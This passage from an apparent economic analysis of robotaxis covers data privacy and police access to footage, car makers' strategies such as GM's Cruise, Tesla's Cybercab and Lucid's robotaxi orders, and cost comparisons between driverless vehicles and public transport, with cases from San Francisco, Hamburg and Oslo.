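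If each of Waymo's 15 cities paid $500,000 a year for continuous road surveys, Waymo would receive $7.5 million. That is about 29 cents per ride at present, more than Uber makes per ride from advertising. With ten times as many rides in the same cities, it would fall to about 3 cents per ride, because a city has no reason to pay more for repeated images of the same streets. An authority that can withdraw a robotaxi company's permits may also ask for this information for free.

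Waymo uses its footage to make maps for its own cars. Google Maps, which Alphabet also owns, would be an obvious customer. Waymo could give it a list of road closures without breaking the restriction on giving Google personal information. Alphabet doesn't publish what such data would be worth to it.

### Consent and opting out

In California, a company can often sell personal data until the customer objects. Waymo's riders can opt out with a switch in the app, but this applies only to that app and device. The FTC order requires GM to ask first, which makes a large difference when most people never change a setting. If one customer in ten changes the default, a company can use the data of 90% of its customers under California's rule and 10% under the FTC's.

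California also limits what a company can do with data it already has. Part of the case against GM was that the company kept OnStar data long after it needed to, then sold the data for another purpose. A robotaxi company that recorded passengers to check for lost phones and later sold the video to an advertiser would probably face the same objection. Californians can also use a state website to send a single deletion request to more than 575 registered data brokers.

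European law requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Waymo relies on consent for personalised ads where the law requires it. It makes maps and tests its cars on the basis of "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people whose data it is. This matters most for pedestrians, who may appear in footage from the cars without having seen a privacy policy. In the UK, they can ask for a copy, and Waymo will provide about 30 seconds of blurred video if they know where and when the car passed.

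Strict rules don't necessarily stop companies from selling data. In 2021 Bertoncello and colleagues thought European companies were much more likely than American ones to sell personalised data, because clearer rules gave them more legal certainty. But GM was selling such data in the United States at the time without proper consent, so not all American companies were that cautious.

### Who has a right to the data

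The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it harder for car makers to keep vehicle data to themselves. Anyone who owns or leases a connected product can get the data it generates and have it sent to another company. For a robotaxi, this right would presumably belong to the company that owns the car, since a passenger only buys a ride. A fleet operator could, for example, have data on brakes and batteries sent to an independent repair shop.

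The Act covers data that the product produces, so it doesn't force a developer to hand over its driving software or everything it has inferred from the recordings. It also prevents the largest internet platforms, including Alphabet, from receiving other companies' data through this right. Car makers can still sell data, but they will find it harder to charge a high price for data their customers can give away.

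China restricts street data to protect national security as well as privacy. Under rules from 2022, collecting coordinates, images and lidar scans with self-driving cars counts as surveying, which requires a licence. Foreign companies have to work with a licensed Chinese firm and need official approval to take the data out of the country. A foreign developer therefore can't simply record Chinese streets and sell the data to a map maker abroad.

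### When the police want the footage

Police can get recordings with a search warrant instead of buying them. Waymo had received at least nine warrants for vehicle footage in San Francisco and Arizona, according to a Guardian report cited in Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*. Such requests often come with a gag order, so the real number could be much higher.

In its transparency report, Google says it received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. According to NPR, the total covers all of Google's platforms as well as Waymo, so it doesn't show how many requests were about robotaxis.

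Waymo can also contact the police itself. In 2026 it reported two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from one of its cars. Waymo disabled the car, and officers detained the teenagers after a report of a firearm. In 2025, police investigating a hit-and-run in Los Angeles used video from a Waymo that happened to have a clear view.

The footage was useful in these cases, and a human taxi driver might have called the police too. But Waymo could lose customers if it gets a reputation for surveillance. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in 2025, demonstrators vandalised its cars, apparently because they feared that police could use the video, though NPR found no evidence that police had done so. If a robotaxi company earned 16 cents a trip from advertising, as Uber does, it would need 125 trips to replace the revenue from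 one lost $20 ride.

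## Why do car makers want something different?

A car maker earns most of its money from selling cars, so it doesn't automatically gain when a car is in use all day. If a robotaxi replaces several private cars, the maker could lose sales. But a car that drives 150 miles a day wears out much sooner than one that is nearly always parked, so its owner has to buy a new one sooner.

### How many cars people would still buy

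Suppose the people of a town own 1,600 cars, drive each one 12,000 miles a year and scrap it after 16 years, so car makers sell them 100 replacements a year. Now suppose everybody gives up their car and makes the same trips by robotaxi. The trips still add up to 19.2 million miles a year, but if 40% of the robotaxis' miles are empty, the fleet has to drive 32 million. At 150 miles a day per car, the town needs 584 robotaxis, so each one replaces 2.7 private cars.

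If a robotaxi lasts 320,000 miles, it wears out in just under six years at that pace, so the operator has to buy 100 a year, as many cars as car makers sold before. If each robotaxi drives 300 miles a day instead, the town needs only 292, and each replaces 5.5 private cars. But they wear out in under three years, so sales are still 100 a year.

The number of private cars that a robotaxi replaces therefore says little about sales. As long as cars wear out through use and not age, this formula gives the yearly sales:

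S = P / ((1−e)·L)

S is the number of cars sold each year, P is the miles that passengers travel, e is the share of miles driven empty, and L is the miles a robotaxi lasts. The table shows the result for the town, where makers used to sell 100 cars a year.

| Miles a robotaxi lasts | 20% empty | 40% empty | 50% empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 120 | 160 | 192 |
| 320,000 | 75 | 100 | 120 |
| 500,000 | 48 | 64 | 77 |

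Empty miles cost a robotaxi operator a lot of money, but they benefit car makers because they wear out cars. The operator would prefer a car that lasts 500,000 miles, but if every maker built one, car sales in the town would fall by about a third. No single maker can prevent this by building less durable cars, because the operator would buy from a competitor.

Cheaper rides could increase car sales by getting people to travel more, while strangers sharing rides would reduce them. Sales also depend on how quickly the cars become outdated. If the operator replaces its 584 cars every five years because their sensors are out of date, it buys about 117 a year, even if the old cars could still drive many more miles.

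Car makers may earn less even if they sell as many cars. The average new car in the United States costs close to $50,000, according to Fortune's *GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars* (2026), so 100 private sales bring in about $5 million. A fleet that buys 100 simple two-seaters at $30,000 each pays $3 million, and it doesn't need leather seats or a car loan from the maker. It may also buy them all from one company, and the other makers would then sell nothing in that town. This helps explain why several makers tried to build their own robotaxi services.

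### Owning the whole service

General Motors bought the San Francisco start-up Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It moved much of the technology and many of the engineers to driver assistance for its own cars.

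GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, gave Fortune two reasons in September 2026. Cruise was "a generation behind on technology", so catching up would have taken a lot more money, and running fleets wasn't GM's business ("We do not run a bus fleet or a taxi fleet"). The second reason is a little odd, since GM knew this when it bought Cruise, and Barra said she would probably make the same purchase again with the information she had then. The first seems more important, because a company that is behind has to pay for years of research before it learns whether it can run a taxi fleet.

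GM could have afforded to continue funding Cruise. General Motors' *GM releases 2026 third-quarter results and updates full-year 2026 guidance* (2026) reports a quarterly profit of $3.3 billion on revenue of $50.0 billion, so Cruise cost about as much as GM now earns in nine months. According to the same announcement, GM's board approved up to $20 billion in share buybacks, twice what the company had spent on Cruise.

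Ford had given up two years earlier. It had backed Argo AI, an AV developer in Pittsburgh, since 2017, and Volkswagen joined in 2020 with cash and assets worth $2.6 billion. Argo then failed to attract new investors, and in October 2022 Ford announced Argo's closure and wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, argued that profitable driverless cars in large numbers were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to develop the technology itself. Ford moved its spending to driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner.

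Farley was too pessimistic if he meant the technology, since Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in 15 cities. He has a better case on profit, because four years later the Alphabet division that includes Waymo is still losing about $2 billion a quarter.

Tesla is the main car maker still trying to own the whole robotaxi business. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*, reports a price of $29,990 for the Cybercab, while the earlier budget for one robotaxi assumed a $100,000 car. If a Cybercab costs $30,000, lasts five years and is proportionally cheaper to finance, the fixed cost falls from $60,000 a year to about $43,000. At 150 miles a day, 40% of them without a passenger, the cost per paid mile falls from $2.33 to $1.82, just below the $1.88 for a human driver and insurance.

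At a fare of $2.50 a mile, and with the same taxes and overheads as the $20 ride, each car would make a profit of about $8,000 a year. If it drove only 120 miles a day, it would lose about $2,000 a year. The estimate also assumes that Tesla can build the car for what it charges, which it may not be able to do yet, and that a two-seater attracts as many passengers as a larger car.

### Supplying the cars

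A car maker that supplies robotaxi companies doesn't need a driving system or an app. Waymo has bought cars from Jaguar, Zeekr and Hyundai, which don't have to care how many passengers Waymo carries until it decides how many more cars to order.

The orders are still small for a large maker. Hyundai sells about 4 million cars a year. If in one year Waymo bought 10,000 Ioniq 5s, half the fleet it wants by the end of 2027, Hyundai's sales would rise by about 0.25%. Such an order would matter more to Zeekr, a much smaller Chinese brand, but its sales to Waymo also depend on American trade policy towards China.

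Hyundai has also invested in self-driving technology itself. It founded Motional in 2020 with Aptiv, a car parts supplier. When Aptiv stopped funding the company in 2024, Hyundai put in close to $1 billion more and took control. The Las Vegas service, launched in December 2026, was the first commercial driverless service for either Hyundai or Motional, whose chief executive, Laura Major, wouldn't say which cities come next, according to TechSpot.

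This gives Hyundai a hedge, because it sells cars to Waymo if Waymo wins and also gets part of the fares if Motional does well. The two businesses could conflict, because Waymo competes with Motional in Las Vegas and may not want to depend on its competitor's owner. So far this hasn't stopped Waymo from fitting its equipment to the Ioniq 5.

### Lucid's large customer

A small car maker's survival could depend on robotaxis. Lucid makes expensive electric cars in Arizona and sells few of them. In the third quarter of 2026 it delivered 3,806 cars and built only 2,954, according to Dnistran's *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory*. It had cut one of the factory's two shifts in June and was trying to sell the cars it had already made.

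24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $350 million, 12% less than analysts expected. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Lucid's main shareholder, increased its loan to the company by $1.75 billion, which Lucid expects will fund it into the last quarter of 2027. Lucid plans to launch a cheaper mid-size car in the second half of that year, so even a short delay could force it to ask for more money. However, it used 30% less cash than in the previous quarter (Lucid, 2026).

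Lucid has turned to robotaxis for extra sales. It supplies the Gravity, a large SUV, for the service that Uber and Nuro are preparing in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that Lucid hopes to put tens of thousands of robotaxis on the road in the United States and Europe. Just over 100 Gravitys were in the driverless tests in November.

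Suppose Uber buys 5,000 Lucids a year at $75,000 each, the middle of the price range Khosrowshahi gave. That would bring in $375 million a year, slightly more than Lucid's current quarterly revenue, and about one in four of its cars would be a robotaxi. To build them, Lucid would probably have to bring back the second shift and order parts months ahead. If Uber then postponed the order by a year because Nuro's software wasn't ready, Lucid would still have to pay for much of this.

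The price may not leave Lucid much profit either. The passenger version of the Gravity starts at $81,750 without any self-driving equipment, and Uber expects to pay less than that for a robotaxi. Private buyers could also pay less than the list price, because Lucid was offering them a $15,000 discount in November. But Lucid's third-quarter revenue came to about $92,000 per car delivered, so a robotaxi would still bring in less than its average sale.

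Uber also has other suppliers. On Uber's second-quarter earnings call, Khosrowshahi said Rivian's planned robotaxi has "a very affordable bill of materials", meaning its parts are cheap. Rivian is also developing the driving system. If its cars arrive in 2028 as planned, Uber can use them to negotiate a lower price with Lucid.

Lucid can protect itself with minimum orders, or by asking Uber to pay for factory equipment in advance. It can also find more customers. It has a plan with Bolt, a European ride-hailing platform, for more than 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, but Lucid can't fund a second shift from a plan alone. The Gravity's range of up to 450 miles is a real advantage for an operator, because a busy car wouldn't have to return to the depot as often as Waymo's Jaguars do.

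### Selling self-driving to private owners

GM now wants to sell self-driving to people who own their cars. Its Super Cruise system steers, brakes and accelerates on mapped roads, so drivers can take their hands off the wheel but still have to watch the road. GM plans to introduce "eyes-off" driving on motorways in the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. Drivers could then read or answer emails on the motorway, but would still have to drive in town.

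Super Cruise had more than 500,000 active subscribers in October 2025, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to General Motors' *GM reports strong Q3 earnings*. Barra (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders* that GM sold more new cars with the system in the second quarter of 2026 than ever before.

The income is still small. At an assumed $25 a month, 500,000 subscribers would pay $150 million a year, less than 0.1% of General Motors' revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, GM also had almost $5 billion in deferred revenue from Super Cruise, OnStar and other offerings. This is mostly money for services that GM still has to provide, often over several years, so it isn't a year's income. It also covers 11 million OnStar subscribers, most of whom don't have Super Cruise.

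GM is interested in eyes-off driving because supplying the software to one more customer costs little. If a million drivers paid $100 a month for it and GM kept two-thirds of the money, GM would earn $800 million a year, or about 6% of its current profit. It wouldn't have to buy robotaxis or pay for the miles they drive without passengers. However, GM would probably have to accept more responsibility for crashes, since it can't blame drivers it has told not to watch the road.

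Tesla has sold self-driving software to private owners for years. In 2024 it cut the price of its supervised system to $99 a month in the United States. Those customers help pay for software that Tesla also uses in its robotaxis, and their cars collect driving data for the company.

Toyota might buy the technology instead of building it. In April 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement with Waymo to explore developing a new autonomous vehicle and using Waymo's technology in privately owned Toyotas. Toyota sells about 10 million vehicles a year. If 1% of one year's buyers paid $100 a month for self-driving, they would bring in $120 million a year, about a third of the revenue that Sacra estimated for Waymo in early 2026. The two companies would share the money, but Waymo wouldn't have to buy or clean the cars.

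A private car is a harder product for Waymo than a robotaxi. Waymo can keep its own fleet in mapped areas and inspect the sensors every day, but a Toyota's owner may drive to a cabin in the mountains when the car's cameras are muddy. GM plans to sell eyes-off driving for motorways first, which would avoid some of these problems.

All these products give people a reason to keep buying cars. Someone who can work during their commute may move further from the office, drive more and need a new car sooner.

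### Shuttles for public transport

Volkswagen lost its driving system when Argo closed, and turned to Mobileye. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA has run shared electric vans with human drivers in Hamburg since 2019, and now offers a driverless version of the ID. Buzz van. Volkswagen presented the production model in June 2025, with 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. MOIA supplies the van together with software to manage a fleet, so a bus company can offer driverless rides without developing the technology. Transport authorities in Hamburg and elsewhere have been testing the vans.

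Sales to public transport won't replace Volkswagen's sales to private customers. If 100 cities each ran 500 vans and replaced them every five years, they would buy 10,000 vans a year, about 0.1% of the roughly 9 million vehicles the Volkswagen group sells annually. The software and support could be worth more. At an assumed $10,000 a year for each of the 50,000 vans, the cities would pay MOIA $500 million a year, though some of that would go to Mobileye.

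A city that wants a service in a quiet suburb may pay for the vans even when few people use them, so a maker depends less on utilisation when it sells to a city than when it sells to a platform. But Volkswagen doesn't rely on cities alone, and in 2025 it agreed to supply thousands of the vans for Uber's network in the United States over ten years, starting in Los Angeles.

### When owners rent out their own cars

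Car makers would have less to fear from robotaxis if ordinary customers owned them. An owner could go to work in a driverless car, let it carry paying passengers during the day and call it back in the evening. Tesla has promised this for years and still aims to let customers add their cars to its network, according to Li and Zardini.

Tesla has begun to sell a suitable car, the Cybercab. Selected customers have been able to order one since November 2026, and deliveries are due to begin in Austin in December. Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that they must also pay $299 a month for the self-driving software. The car and ten years of use therefore cost about $65,600, more than half of it for the subscription. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the fee is too high, so it may fall.

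The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so it can be used only within Tesla's robotaxi areas. Tesla can change those areas, so an owner who lives near the edge of one could end up with a car that can't drive them home.

Buyers provide the money to build a Cybercab, and they pay Tesla a subscription worth about $3,600 a year even if the car never carries a passenger. That could make selling the car worthwhile for Tesla even if it can earn $8,000 a year, as in the example. Tesla would also have a conflict of interest if it ran its own cars on the same network, because it would decide whether the next passenger got a Tesla-owned car or a customer's.

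Li and Zardini examine when renting out a car pays, using a model in which people decide whether to own an AV and how many hours to rent it out. In the basic version, a rider pays $18.75 an hour and the platform keeps 25%. After spending $6 an hour to run the car, the owner has about $8 left for each hour with a passenger, or slightly less if the car drives far to pick people up. In the model, an ordinary car costs $31.72 a day and an AV costs at least that much.

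| Daily cost of owning the AV | Paid hours needed to cover it |
|---|---|
| $31.72 | 3.9 |
| $41.72 | 5.2 |
| $61.72 | 7.7 |

An owner who needs the car anyway can gain from renting it out for much less than this, as long as the income makes up for sometimes having to wait for the car. Someone who buys an AV purely as an investment has to cover its whole cost. An investment is more likely to be profitable when AVs are expensive, because fewer people own one and the cars for rent are busier. In a dense city where an AV cost $61.72 a day, rented cars carried passengers for 8.8 hours of a 12-hour day (73%), enough to make a profit.

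At 25 miles an hour, the model's fare comes to 75 cents a mile, less than a third of today's ordinary ride-hailing fare. Early owners could earn much more if they were allowed to charge today's prices. The model describes a later market in which many people rent out cars and rides are cheap.

Li and Zardini find no workable market if everybody needs a car during the same four hours, because the cars are available only when nobody wants them. If travel is spread over eight hours, the market works only in dense places with cheap AVs.

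Wang, Zhang and Ma (2026) look at the same business from the platform's side in *Sharing economy in the era of full automation*. In their study, the platform owns some AVs and can rent private ones by the hour to serve passengers it would otherwise turn away. Renting is profitable when private cars are available at the times and places where passengers want to travel, owners don't insist on having them back long before they need them, and the cars don't have to drive far between rides.

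For example, suppose a passenger wants an 8-mile ride priced at $20, and the car then has to return to its owner's district. The platform pays the owner $8 for an hour and spends $4.80 on running the car for 16 miles, a total of $12.80, so the ride is worth serving. If the round trip runs into a second rental hour, the total rises to $20.80, and the platform loses money unless the car picks up another passenger. Unlike Staten Island in the New York simulation, some outlying areas in the researchers' Chicago case study got good service, because fewer passengers there competed for cars.

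### Who wants private ownership to last?

Letting people rent out their cars doesn't necessarily increase ownership. In one of Li and Zardini's cases, 34% of people would own an AV if nobody could rent one out. With renting, 24% of people gave up ownership because they could easily get a ride, while 12% bought an AV as an investment, so ownership fell to 23%. The remaining cars drive more and wear out sooner, which makes the fall less harmful to car makers than it looks.

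But in the simulations, a platform that set its fare and commission to earn as much as possible never reduced car ownership. When AVs were expensive, it raised ownership by about 6 percentage points. A platform that relies on private cars therefore has much the same interest as a car maker, because people have to buy the cars before it can offer rides. When AVs were cheap, the platform could have cut ownership by about 10 percentage points by giving up 11% of its revenue. Its shareholders would probably oppose that, even though a city might favour it.

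Uber's interest in private car ownership depends on who provides the robotaxis. If Uber or investors own them, each household that gives up its car becomes a better customer. If private owners provide them, Uber avoids buying a fleet, but it needs people to keep buying cars and risks the price war in Siddiq and Taylor's model.

Waymo earns nearly all its income from passengers, but its agreement with Toyota gives it a way to profit from car owners too. Tesla wants both groups as customers. GM has chosen to focus on privately owned cars, while Lucid needs any customer who will order enough cars.

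How much these differences matter will probably depend on the fare. An ordinary car costs about $11,600 a year, based on Li and Zardini's figure of $31.72 a day. At today's $2.50 a mile, that would buy 4,600 miles of rides, so robotaxis are mainly an alternative to cars that people seldom use. At $1 a mile, it would buy 11,600 miles, nearly as far as the average car is driven in the example, and car makers could lose many of their private customers. Owners of old cars would be harder to persuade. At the 52 cents a mile that Nunes and Hernandez calculated for a used car, driving 12,000 miles costs about $6,200 a year, little more than half the price of the same distance by robotaxi at $1 a mile.

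## What do public transport authorities want from driverless vehicles?

A transport authority plans, funds or runs the buses, trams and trains in an area. Voters judge it on whether buses reach the places where people live, whether poorer passengers can afford them and whether disabled people can use them. They also expect it to keep traffic moving. Few of these services pay for themselves, so the authority has to do all this within a limited subsidy.

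Public transport authorities want to carry many passengers and also to serve people who have no other way to travel, and these goals often conflict. An authority with money for one more bus can add it to a busy avenue, where it will be full, or send it round a quiet housing estate, where a few people have no other way to reach a doctor. A ride-hailing platform would choose the avenue, but an authority may have to choose the estate. Driverless vehicles could make the estate much cheaper to serve, but they could also take passengers and road space away from the buses on the avenue.

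### What bus drivers cost

American agencies spent $28.0 billion on running buses in 2023, according to federal statistics in the *2025 Public Transportation Fact Book* (2025) from APTA, the industry's trade association. Wages and benefits made up $17.9 billion of that, or 64%. This includes pay for mechanics and office staff, but about 69% of bus employees work in vehicle operations, most of them presumably as drivers. If vehicle operations staff earn the average for bus employees, they account for about 44% of the cost of running buses. The true share may be higher, because agencies also paid contractors $3.3 billion, some of which went to drivers.

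The driver's wage made up 42% of the cost of the $20 ride, so authorities and platforms could save a similar share of their costs. But passengers on a bus share the cost of its driver, so the saving per passenger depends on how full the bus is.

An American bus costs about $15 for each mile in service, and the average passenger travels 3.7 miles. If self-driving equipment and remote assistance cost $50,000 a year per bus, or about $1.80 a mile, a bus without a driver would cost about $10.20 a mile. The table compares this with the robotaxi from the earlier budget, which costs $2.33 per paid mile.

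| Vehicle | People on board | Cost per passenger with a driver | Cost per passenger without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bus | 40 | $1.39 | $0.94 |
| Average American bus | 6.6 | $8.40 | $5.70 |
| Near-empty bus | 2 | $27.80 | $18.90 |
| Robotaxi with one passenger | 1 | – | $8.60 |
| Robotaxi with an average party | 1.4 | – | $6.20 |

The average American bus trip already costs about as much per passenger as a robotaxi trip with one rider. This comparison slightly favours the bus, because its operating figures leave out the price of the vehicle. Including what agencies spent on new buses in 2023 would add about 75 cents to the average trip.

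A bus with a driver is cheaper than the robotaxi if it carries more than about nine people. The bus on the busy avenue easily carries that many. On the estate, the authority would save money by paying for car rides instead, even if the cars had human drivers and cost today's $2.50 a mile.

Passengers pay an average of 95 cents per bus trip, about 11% of what the trip costs to provide. A robotaxi company can't offer a $6 ride for 95 cents for long, so affordable fares will need a subsidy whether people travel by bus or robotaxi.

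Robotaxis also use far more road space per passenger than a full bus. Carrying 40 bus passengers at an average of 1.4 per car would take 29 cars. If 40% of the cars' miles were driven empty, they would drive a combined 48 miles for every mile the bus drove.

Public transport authorities could save the most per passenger on vans booked in advance, which carry many people who can't use ordinary buses because of a disability. American agencies spent $7.4 billion on this "demand response" service in 2023, or $46 per trip, of which fares covered $3.37. The service provided about 5% as many trips as ordinary buses but cost 26% as much. At $2.33 a mile, a robotaxi would make the average 7.9-mile trip for about $18. But van drivers also secure wheelchairs and help people to the door, so some passengers would still need an attendant, and paying for one would use up much of the saving.

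Many operators are also short of drivers, according to *Automated Mobility* (2026), a position paper by UITP, the international association of public transport. Automation could let these operators run buses that they now cancel. UITP suggests that buses could also drive themselves around the depot to be refuelled and cleaned, which would leave drivers more time for passengers. A bus that drives itself only in a depot is probably much easier to build than one that can drive itself in a city centre.

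### A Swiss forecast of the cheapest way to travel

Bösch, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services*, made the best-known comparison of driverless taxis, buses and private cars. They added up what each vehicle costs to buy, insure, fuel, clean and manage in Switzerland, with and without a driver, then divided the total by the distance its passengers travel. Their approximate results for cities follow, in Swiss francs per passenger-kilometre (a franc was then worth about a dollar).

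| Way of travelling | With a human driver | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Private car | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Taxi for one party | 2.73 | 0.41 |
| Taxi shared with strangers | – | 0.29 |
| City bus | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Automation reduces the cost of a taxi the most, because one or two passengers cover the driver's whole wage. But it also halves the cost of a bus, so the bus remains the cheapest choice in a dense city. Bösch and colleagues found that smaller shared vehicles were more efficient where too few people travel in the same direction to fill a bus.

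A private car costs more per kilometre than a driverless taxi in this comparison, but the car's cost includes the purchase price. People who already own a car compare the taxi fare with the cost of fuel and parking, and usually drive.

The forecast for taxis, about 66 cents per passenger-mile, now looks much too low. The robotaxi in the earlier budget costs $1.66 per passenger-mile with an average-sized party. The researchers assumed that self-driving equipment would add about a fifth to the price of a car. On some of Waymo's Jaguars, the equipment more than doubled the price, though sensors have since become cheaper.

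The researchers were more accurate about the work that remains without a driver. They expected servicing and management to make up more than half the cost of a shared driverless fleet. In the earlier budget, depots, cleaning, remote assistance and mapping account for 47% of the fixed cost.

The Swiss bus figures don't transfer well to the United States. An American bus costs about $1.40 per passenger-kilometre, nearly three times as much as in Switzerland, probably in large part because it carries fewer people. A robotaxi could therefore compete with many American bus routes long before it could compete with a bus in Zurich.

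### Did ride-hailing take passengers from buses?

A bus costs just as much to run with one fewer passenger, so if the average bus loses one of its 6.6 passengers, the cost per passenger trip rises from $8.40 to $9.90. The authority may then run fewer buses, which makes the service worse and drives away more passengers.

Traffic adds to the problem. A route with a one-hour round trip needs 10 buses to run every six minutes. If traffic makes the trip take 10% longer, the route needs an 11th bus and more drivers to keep the same frequency.

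The effect of Uber and Lyft on traffic gives some idea of what robotaxis might do. In *Do Transportation Network Companies Decrease or Increase Congestion?*, Erhardt and colleagues (2019) compared traffic in San Francisco in 2010, before ride-hailing became common, with traffic in 2016. They estimated the number of ride-hailing trips from data the two apps sent to phones, then used the city's traffic model to calculate what traffic in 2016 would have been with the same growth in population and jobs but no ride-hailing.

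On weekdays, time lost to congestion rose by 62%. In the model without ride-hailing, it rose by only 22%, so Uber and Lyft seem to account for almost two-thirds of the increase. This estimate depends on the quality of the traffic model, because anything the model leaves out can look like an effect of ride-hailing. But the result is plausible, since the apps' cars were concentrated on the busiest streets and drove many miles without passengers.

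The evidence is more divided on whether ride-hailing takes passengers from public transport. In *Understanding the Recent Transit Ridership Decline in Major US Cities*, Graehler, Mucci and Erhardt (2019) studied public transport in 22 large American cities from 2002 to 2018. After accounting for changes in service, fares, fuel prices and population, they found that bus ridership fell by 1.7%, and underground and other heavy rail ridership by 1.3%, for each year after ride-hailing arrived. At that rate, a bus network would lose almost 13% of its passengers in eight years.

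Hall, Palsson and Price (2018), in *Is Uber a Substitute or Complement for Public Transit?*, found instead that ridership at the average American transport agency was about 5% higher two years after Uber arrived. They compared cities by when Uber arrived and how popular it became, as measured by Google searches. Ridership rose more in large cities and at small agencies. Uber may have helped by getting people to stations, or home at night after the last bus.

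The studies may disagree partly because they averaged over different agencies and years. Hall and colleagues included many small agencies, whose gains add up to few passengers, and their data ended in 2015, when Uber was still small in most places. Graehler and colleagues looked only at big cities and included three more years. But these differences don't fully explain the disagreement, because Hall and colleagues found larger gains in big cities than in small ones.

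Graehler and colleagues measured ride-hailing mainly by the number of years since it arrived, so their estimate could include the effects of other things that grew over the same years, such as working from home. Hall and colleagues had to assume that cities Uber entered early would have followed the same trend as those it entered late if Uber had not arrived. That may not be true, because Uber chose its cities for commercial reasons.

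*Do Transportation Network Companies Increase or Decrease Transit Ridership?* (2021), a later study of San Francisco by Erhardt and other colleagues, avoids some of these problems by comparing bus ridership with the number of ride-hailing trips in the same parts of the city. It found that ride-hailing reduced bus ridership by about 10% and had no clear effect on light rail. This seems the best guide for Waymo's largest market. It also makes sense that a car would replace a slow bus more often than a train that avoids traffic.

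### What California's records show about robotaxis

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of how robotaxis affect public transport. Robotaxis are still too few to matter much nationally. Each week, Waymo carries about 700,000 people on half a million rides, while American buses provide about 64 million trips. But robotaxis are concentrated in a few cities, and their effect there could be much larger.

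Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analyses what Waymo reported to California's regulator from August 2023 to December 2025. Waymo's cars drove 86 million miles and made 13.8 million trips. The average ride was about 3.4 miles long, close to the 3.7 miles of an average American bus trip. The similar distances suggest that Waymo and buses compete for some of the same trips, though they don't prove that people switched from the bus.

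The cars carried passengers for only 54% of the miles they drove. That share rose from 36% in the first month as the service grew, then levelled off at 55 to 57% from mid-2025. The larger fleet shortened the drive to each pickup. Cars also waited less between rides, about 18 minutes by the end of 2025. But the share of miles they drove while waiting for a request or moving to another area showed no clear trend.

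The newest figures don't suggest that growth will solve this. The share of miles that Waymo's cars drove empty in California rose to 47.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard's analysis of the regulator's data. Amazon's Zoox, which is much smaller, drove 56.7% of its miles empty in June, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*, which tracks the same reports. Human ride-hailing drivers aren't much better than Waymo, as estimates put their empty share at just over 40%.

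At Waymo's latest share of empty miles, its cars drive 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. If passengers would otherwise have driven their own car, the trip creates nearly twice as much traffic, although they no longer have to look for parking. If they would have taken an Uber, traffic from the trip rises by about 15%. If they would have taken a bus, all the driving is extra, because the bus still runs.

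Abdelhalim also found that the average stayed at about 1.4 people per trip. Sharing rides with strangers could reduce traffic, but so far robotaxi passengers mostly travel alone or with people they know.

A robotaxi's operator pays for the electricity and wear when the car drives empty, but not for the delay it causes to others. At 30 cents a mile, a robotaxi circling at 10 miles an hour costs its operator $3 an hour. Parking in a city centre often costs more, so the operator may save money by letting the car circle. The delay hardly matters at three in the morning, but at half past five in the afternoon the car can hold up a bus with 40 people on it.

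### Ten vans in Hamburg

European authorities hope to offer cheaper rides without adding traffic by running shared driverless vans themselves. In July 2026, selected Hamburg residents began booking rides in self-driving Volkswagen vans, according to MOIA (2026), which supplies the vans. Passengers going in the same direction share a van and get on and off at fixed points. Rides are free, and the service covers parts of three districts.

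MOIA is using up to 10 vans. Hochbahn, Hamburg's bus and underground operator, is adding shuttles from another manufacturer, HOLON, for a combined total of up to 20 vehicles. The federal government is providing €26 million, or €1.3 million for each of 20 vehicles, though this also pays for research and preparing the service. Each vehicle will have a safety driver for the whole project, so Hamburg isn't saving on drivers' wages yet.

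Munich is at an earlier stage. In September its vehicles were still driving without passengers and with safety staff, according to Abendzeitung's *Erste und letzte Meile attraktiver machen* (2026). The city plans to test a self-driving bus by mid-2027. Commercial competition may arrive soon, since AFP reported that Waymo has also announced plans for Germany.

Full-size buses have had mixed results. In Stavanger, Norway, a bus made by the Turkish company Karsan drove the same route for about three years with a safety driver. The road authority has now approved it to run without one, a first in Europe according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026). In Gothenburg, a tram hit a self-driving bus from behind about an hour after the bus entered service. The authorities withdrew its permit, and the transport company abandoned that part of the project. The project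 leader says in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* that city-centre traffic is too complex for today's technology. A fixed route is easier to automate, but it is less useful to the authority in places with few passengers.

### Oslo's plan for thousands of shared cars

Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, has published the most detailed accounts of what a driverless service might cost. It started with five Chinese NIO cars, fitted with Mobileye's driving system, in a suburban area of about 20 square kilometres. The project cost 69.5 million kroner, according to Ruter's *Adapting Autonomous Vehicle Technology for Public Transport in Norway* (2025). Much of that was spent adapting the technology to Norwegian roads and winters.

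Harlem (2026) reported for Ruter in *Selvkjøringspiloten* that the service had carried 5,100 passengers on 4,300 trips by January 2026. Trips averaged only 1.8 kilometres and often started or ended at a station or shopping centre. The cars drove themselves 72% of the time, and a safety operator drove the rest of the time. Only 526 of the trips, or 12%, were shared with other passengers.

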